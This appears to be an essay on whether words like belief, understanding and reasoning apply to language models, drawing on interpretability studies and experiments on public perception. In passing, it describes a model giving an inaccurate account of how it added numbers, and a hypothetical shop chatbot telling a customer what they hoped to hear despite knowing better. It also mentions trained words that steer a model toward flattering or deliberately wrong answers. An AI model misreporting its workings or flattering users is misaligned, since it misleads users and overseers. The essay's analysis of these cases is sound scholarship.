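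The evidence about how models use representations of truth is narrow. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark moved activations along a truth direction and made models label false statements as true and true ones as false. But a belief should affect more than how a model labels statements. A driver who learns that a bridge is closed will plan another route and warn a friend who is about to set out. Researchers could test for this by changing a model's state for "the bridge is closed" and then asking it for directions without mentioning the bridge. If the model labelled the sentence differently but gave the same directions, the state would be a poor candidate for a belief.

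### How sure is a model?

People believe some things more firmly than others, and developers would like to know how confident a model is. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that none of the three main ways of measuring that confidence is reliable.

The simplest method is to ask. But the model's reply, such as "I'm 90% sure", is itself a sample of generated text, and another sample might contain a different number. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. The result depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. If the model gives answer i the score zᵢ, the probability of sampling that answer at temperature T is

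exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives "Warsaw" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. It will give "Warsaw" about 94% of the time at 0.5 and about 67% at 2. Nothing inside the model has changed, so these percentages can't all be its degree of belief.

Researchers could instead read the probabilities directly, always at a temperature of 1. Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of tokens, while a degree of belief concerns a proposition. A model might divide its probability between "Warsaw", "It's Warsaw" and "The capital is Warsaw", so each looks unlikely even though they all mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning would help with this, but not with the deeper problem that a model trained only to predict text may give "Warsaw" a high probability just because people usually write it.

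This objection is strong against treating any of these numbers as a model's exact degree of belief, but it doesn't rule out rougher comparisons. People don't have exact numbers in their heads either, but we can still tell that Henry is surer of his own name than of where he left his keys. If a model's probabilities, its stated confidence and how often it checked its answers all varied together, it would be reasonable to say that the model was more confident of some things than others.

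### From an eye to a clock face

Understanding seems to come in more varieties than belief. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections and describe three tiers of it.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. In one model, researchers found a feature for eyes that was active for descriptions in several languages, for the colon in the smiley ":)", and for computer code that draws an eye. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things that happen to be related in fact, such as Marie Curie and physics, and may track changes. Othello-GPT is the main example of tracking changes. When it was trained on championship games instead of random ones, its choice of move depended on squares all over the board, including some that did not affect whether the move was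 legal. Beckmann and Queloz think this resembles how experts see a position as a whole.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Their best example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", where counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. 55 + 71 is therefore 13, which is 126 minus 113. The network soon got every sum in its training data right but nearly all new ones wrong, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

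The researchers worked out what it had learned. It treats each number as an angle, so that 113 would be a full turn, and adds the angles α and β with a formula from trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A similar formula gives the sine. Because a full turn ends where it began, the network never has to subtract 113. It then scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the total. Neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 score nearly as well as 13, so the network uses several circles that turn at different rates, and only the right answer scores well on all of them. Nanda's group disabled parts of the network and showed that this method had been developing while the network still relied on memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply as this penalty removed what the network had memorised.

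This clearly illustrates the difference between memorising a table and having a general method. But a clock also adds hours by turning through angles and gets every sum right, and nobody thinks clocks understand arithmetic. Unlike the clock, the network learned its method from examples. Someone who understands the principle can also recognise it elsewhere, such as when working out which day of the week it will be in 100 days. A network that accepts only pairs of numbers has no opportunity to do that.

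A chatbot can be asked how it did a task, but it may not be able to report the method it used. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is the method taught in school and also works, but isn't the one they had traced. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models keep using simple shortcuts alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Saying which mechanism a model uses for a task is therefore more informative than saying that it understands arithmetic.

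### Beliefs without nausea

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers the view that language models are mindless machines and that attributing any mental state to them is both false and inappropriate. Some hold this view because they think a mind requires consciousness, or states whose functions evolved. Others argue that a model only predicts tokens, but Shevlin rejects this argument by appealing to Marr's levels of analysis.

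A stronger but more limited argument for rejection is that a model's statement that it believes or wants something is weak evidence that it does. Chatbots often talk about their feelings, but they learned from text in which people constantly do so, and they would talk this way whether or not they felt anything. Their claims about themselves can also be absurd. A version of Claude running a vending machine in Anthropic's offices said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The case that a model believes or wants something therefore has to rest on what it does and what happens inside it.

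Shevlin also points out that mental words differ in how much they imply about inner workings. About 4% of people report having little or no mental imagery, yet they can judge whether two objects have the same shape when one has been rotated. We say that they do the task without imagery, rather than with another kind of imagery, because the word implies a particular way of doing it. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and nausea is an even clearer example. Belief and desire are comparatively shallow. If we met aliens with cities and art but nothing like our emotions or senses, we would still have to talk about what they believed and wanted.

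Shevlin therefore suggests that models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. On this view, belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states and how much emotion goes with it. Some human states fall between belief and non-belief. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a member of their family, but they don't work out who arranged the switch or why. A chatbot's states may combine with others more freely than this delusion does, but have no emotion attached and last for only one conversation.

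This proposal lets us describe how a model's states resemble beliefs instead of arguing about whether they are beliefs. Its weakness is that almost any system has states that resemble beliefs in some respect. A chess program, for example, has states that respond to its opponent's moves. Shevlin answers that those states concern only chess, whereas a language model's cover nearly everything people write about. But this breadth is not enough if the states are inconsistent with one another.

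### Whose beliefs would they be?

Several parts of the ordinary concept of belief fit language models fairly well. Some of their states carry information that many answers depend on. A user can add one fact without disturbing the rest, and the model can combine it with others to reach a conclusion. But the concept also assumes that a belief stays the same when the question changes and that it belongs to one lasting subject, and these assumptions fit language models badly.

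If a language model has beliefs, they could belong to its weights, but the same weights run many conversations at once and produce arguments for opposite conclusions in different ones. The beliefs could instead belong to the agent in a single conversation, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest. But a single conversation can contain two characters who disagree, as when a user asks for a debate between an astronomer and someone who thinks the Earth is flat. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of chatbots as playing roles. Shevlin replies that an actor who plays a murderer has real intentions, such as giving a good performance, and that we would still need to explain what is playing the chatbot's roles. People also present themselves differently to a priest and to a drinking companion, but each person has only one body, and someone who wants to drive home has to look for the keys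 in one place or another.

The comparison with planets and phlogiston helps us decide whether to revise the concept of belief or drop it. If something in a model does most of what beliefs do, we were wrong about some properties of belief, as Ptolemy was about planets. The most promising revision limits a belief to one conversation. Researchers can test whether a model that is told the keys are in the refrigerator sends people there, advises against unplugging the refrigerator before they've looked, and answers consistently when questions are reworded, until someone says that the keys have moved. If the answers conflict even within a conversation, we should stop calling the state behind them a belief.

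The concept of desire needs more revision to apply to language models. A coding agent may pursue a goal for hours, and we can predict its next steps from that goal, but it will pursue a different one as soon as its instructions change. Such a goal is closer to an employee's assignment than to something the employee wants.

Dropping the concept of belief altogether would also remove a distinction developers need. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a coat is in stock when it isn't. The model may have the wrong information about the coat, or it may have the right information and still produce the answer the customer hoped for. Correcting the stock list would solve only the first problem. To tell the two apart, developers have to find out what the model takes to be true, separately from the answer it gives.

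## Do these models need new words?

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with the chatbot LaMDA and claimed that it was conscious and a person. In *The Model Is The Message*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject the claim but think it too easy to say that Lemoine was tricked. Unlike ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that gave scripted replies, LaMDA composed new sentences and adapted them to what Lemoine seemed to want to hear. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas conclude that "reality has outpaced the available language" and call for more precise terms.

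One thought experiment illustrates the trouble with the word "comprehension". A person who has always lived on the shore drowns in a lake. The drowning person learns something about water that the people watching don't know, but the watchers understand water in other ways. A language model may likewise comprehend some things about the world and not others.

This example shows that one word covers several abilities. We can distinguish them by adding qualifiers to the old word, as Beckmann and Queloz do with their three tiers of understanding. The case for wholly new words is stronger if models contain something that no combination of old words describes.

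### Truth, skin or sun

Cappelen and Dever think models might have such "alien" contents, though they call their discussion speculative. They imagine that people in some community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a computer system the community's medical records, weather data, traffic records and social media posts. The system finds a common factor and gives a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as examples. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across categories like "disease" and "weather", so we couldn't even say what kind of thing it was.

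Cappelen and Dever find some possible evidence in a 2023 study by Steven Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe what activates individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to the word "police". The best description of another was that it had to do with truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of a neuron's behaviour.

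A neuron that responds to truth, skin and sun may simply help encode each of these familiar things. Researchers could test this by checking how later layers use the neuron. If those layers process all three in the same way, the model may have a category that we lack, but if they use other neurons to distinguish the three, it probably doesn't.

If a model has an alien category, we can easily coin a word for it, but it is harder to make the word mean that category. Suppose a machine flashes a red light whenever it detects something in the category. We could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that makes the red light flash", but we would learn no more from this than from pointing at the machine. Cappelen and Dever want the word to mean the feature itself. People sometimes manage this by relying on experts, as when someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm". Cappelen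 and Dever aren't sure we can rely on a machine in the same way, since it may not know anything about the subject.

### Coining words for a machine

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, but they are hopeful that people can learn a machine's concepts. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

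Hewitt and colleagues also think that familiar labels encourage researchers to find what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. If researchers called what it tracks "sentiment_M" instead, with M for machine, they would remember that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

One objection to coining new words is that we can always describe a new concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but they ask us to imagine doing without the word "house". We would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat".

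They also found a way to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust only the vector the new word starts with, which we can call *E*. Training looks for the *E* that minimises the average of

L(x, y_c, y_r)

where x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a response the researchers want and y_r is one they don't. The loss L falls as the model comes to favour y_c over y_r.

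In one experiment, researchers asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guesses have a 69% chance of hitting a given number within 10 tries. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. When the prompt included a word trained to produce varied responses, Gemma found the number in far fewer tries.

That experiment taught a human concept, variety, to a machine, while another tried to learn a concept from one. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a new word, "good_M", on the ones it rated highest and lowest. They then asked for answers that were "extremely good_M", which Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, and "extremely not good_M", which it rated 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. This is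 a real discovery about Gemma's ratings, but it can be stated in ordinary English by saying that Gemma gives refusals low ratings.

A follow-up provides a more direct comparison between new words and old ones. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven kinds of response, including flattering, short and deliberately wrong ones. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the target:

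(score with the word − usual score) / (target score − usual score)

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's English description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap. When the target was to use the word "like" very often, the new word closed the whole gap, but the description closed only 32% of it.

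English did nearly as well as the new words, but both experiments used targets that English already describes, so neither tested a concept like "gloobish".

In the follow-up, Gemma also listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. That may exaggerate how strange the result is, since a person might also guess that a "lack answer" has something missing. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a familiar word affects a model as it would a person.

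### The motor complained

In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, Queloz defends using the old words as metaphors. If we hear that "the motor complained", we work out which parts of complaining apply to a motor. We infer that something is wrong with it, but not that it is unhappy. Queloz thinks "understanding" works similarly when people apply it to AI.

On this view, a concept connects the conditions for applying it to the conclusions we draw when we do. We say that people understand a subject if they grasp how things in it are connected and can handle new cases. We then infer that we can trust them on it, that they are conscious, and that they are responsible for what they say. When we apply "understand" to a language model, we can keep the inference about trust if the evidence supports it and drop the one about consciousness.

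Queloz uses this to explain why people disagree so much. Some notice the inferences that carry over and conclude that the word applies as it stands, while others notice the ones that don't and reject the word. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly treats the two positions as opposite errors.

Cappelen and Dever deny that such talk is figurative. Someone who says that a motor complained will admit, if pressed, that it only made a noise. But someone who says that Claude answered a question will usually insist that it really did.

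Queloz replies that a metaphor can become so familiar that nobody notices it. If we ask whether a river *really* runs past the mill, people will say yes. Another of Cappelen and Dever's tests is harder to answer. "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude" sounds normal, whereas "Anna runs past the mill every morning, and so does the river" sounds like a joke. This suggests that "answered" has the same sense for Simon and Claude, though it doesn't show which of the inferences we usually draw about Simon also hold for Claude. *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language* proposes to settle that one inference at a time, by examining how the models work.

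### Does "reasoning" say anything more?

Some people would avoid these words and say only that models match statistical patterns. Queloz argues that this doesn't work, because some pattern-matching is reliable and some isn't. To explain the difference, we have to say that the reliable kind follows the structure of the subject matter, which brings back the distinctions we used to make with words like "reasoning".

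A shop might accept returns within 30 days if the customer has the receipt and hasn't worn the item. One chatbot refuses any request that resembles those refused in the past, for example because both mention a party. Another changes its answer only when one of the three conditions changes. Both match patterns, but only the second will correctly handle a customer who bought a coat for a party and never wore it. We can predict this equally well by saying that the second chatbot does "reliable pattern-matching that follows the structure of the domain" or that it reasons about returns. The longer description is safer in one respect, because "reasoning" might lead us to expect that the chatbot can handle tax law too.

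But the phrase is less specific than "reasoning" about how the chatbot reaches its answer. Three yes-or-no conditions give only eight cases, so someone could list the right decision for each in a table. The table would follow the shop's rules perfectly, but nobody would say that it reasons. "Reasoning" implies that the chatbot works out, for example, whether 30 days have passed and then uses the result. We can also say in plain words that the chatbot computes intermediate results and that its answer depends on them. Researchers could test that by altering one of those results.

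With that addition, the long description seems to cover everything in "reasoning" except the implications about consciousness and responsibility, which Queloz doesn't want to carry over. So Queloz is right that "only statistics" leaves out distinctions we need, but we can draw them without the word "reasoning". The best reason to keep the word is that it is short, and Hewitt and colleagues claim the same advantage for new words.

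A short word can also let a writer claim more than the evidence supports. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives the example of a well-known paper that Jason Wei and colleagues titled "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". In the text, they leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms. He suggests starting with less loaded terms that AI researchers already use, such as "goals" and "probabilities", and refining them as we learn more.

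### Do mental words mislead people?

Critics of the old vocabulary often say it misleads the public about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim on 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people might lose control of it.

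The researchers compared how well the data fitted the hypotheses that the wording had an effect and that it had none. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group read about the dangers of AI and afterwards had a much more negative view of its impact on society, so the result wasn't because people's opinions are hard to change in one sitting.

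*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) found that its 954 participants were no more likely overall to trust a product when its description made it sound human.

These results are reassuring, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether models can think or understand, which is where we would most expect mental words to have an effect. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked about this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed 470 participants either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who had watched the companion video and 2.40 among the rest.

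Chen and colleagues found the same effect nine months later with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of a chatbot. They agreed with the chatbot about 75% of the time whichever video they had watched, but those who had watched the machine video were less likely than the others to accept self-contradictory answers. The videos also differed in what they said about the models, so we can't attribute these effects to the choice of words alone.

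There is some evidence that wording affects blame. In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people held an AI system more responsible for a picture when the researchers described the system as an artist instead of a tool. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose bad advice put people in hospital. In one version it "tried to provide" good advice, and in the other a company had designed it to do so. Average blame for the chatbot was almost the same, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. Only students with little experience of AI blamed it more in the first version. The statistical analysis suggested that the first version reduced blame for the company, but average blame for the company was slightly higher in that version (72.1 against 69.3),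 so this needs a larger study.

Overall, changing a few words seems to matter less than changing what a text says about AI, which weakens the case for banning mental words from newspapers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend describing specific capacities instead. For example, a company might say that its chatbot stores a customer's last ten orders, not that it "remembers" the customer. They also coin "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. The term is easy to learn because it builds on an existing word.

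### One rhyme, four descriptions

For researchers, unlike the public, the risk is that a word will lead them to expect the wrong result from their next experiment. We can compare the vocabularies on this point by using each to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" before writing the line.

Now suppose that researchers try something new. Halfway through the line, they replace the features for "rabbit" with features for "cabbages".

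| Vocabulary | Description of the original result | What it predicts about the new intervention | False expectations it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentalistic | The model wants a rhyme and intends to end the line with "rabbit". | If it still wants a rhyme, it will avoid "cabbages" and find another word that rhymes. | It will protect its goal from interference and be able to report its plan. |
| Representational | A state stands for the word that will end the line. | The rest of the line will lead up to "cabbages" and suit a plural noun. | The word is stored in one place, which every later step consults. |
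| Functional | "Grab it" activates certain features, which make "rabbit" and words leading up to it more likely. | "Rabbit" will become less likely. Nothing follows about "cabbages" until someone tests those features. | The features will have the same effects elsewhere, such as in an article about pets. |
| Dynamical | Before the line begins, the activations enter a region from which the text usually ends in "rabbit". | The ending will change only if the replacement moves the activations far enough. | The activations will return to their old path after any disturbance. |

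When Lindsey's group added features for "green" in an earlier experiment, the model wrote a line that led up to that word even though it doesn't rhyme. It will probably do the same with "cabbages", which favours the representational description. Someone could defend the mentalistic description by saying that the researchers changed the model's intention, but then both descriptions would make the same prediction.

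The mentalistic description works better in another case. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", which also rhymes. We would expect this if the model had the goal of rhyming, but we couldn't predict the replacement just from knowing that a state stands for "rabbit". Under the mentalistic description, we would expect a third rhyme if researchers suppressed "habit" as well.

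We could predict "cabbages" from a functional description if we added the rule that features for any word make the line lead up to that word. But to apply the rule, we have to know which word the features are for, and the representational description includes that information. We would need similar labels to predict the new ending from the dynamical description. But the dynamical description leads researchers to measure how large a change the model can absorb and whether the same change has less effect later in the line, which the other descriptions leave out.

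We could also follow Hewitt and colleagues and call the state a "plan_M". The new word wouldn't imply that the model can report its plan or will defend it. But readers couldn't use the word to predict anything about "cabbages" until somebody explained that a plan_M is a state that stands for a coming word and shapes the words before it.
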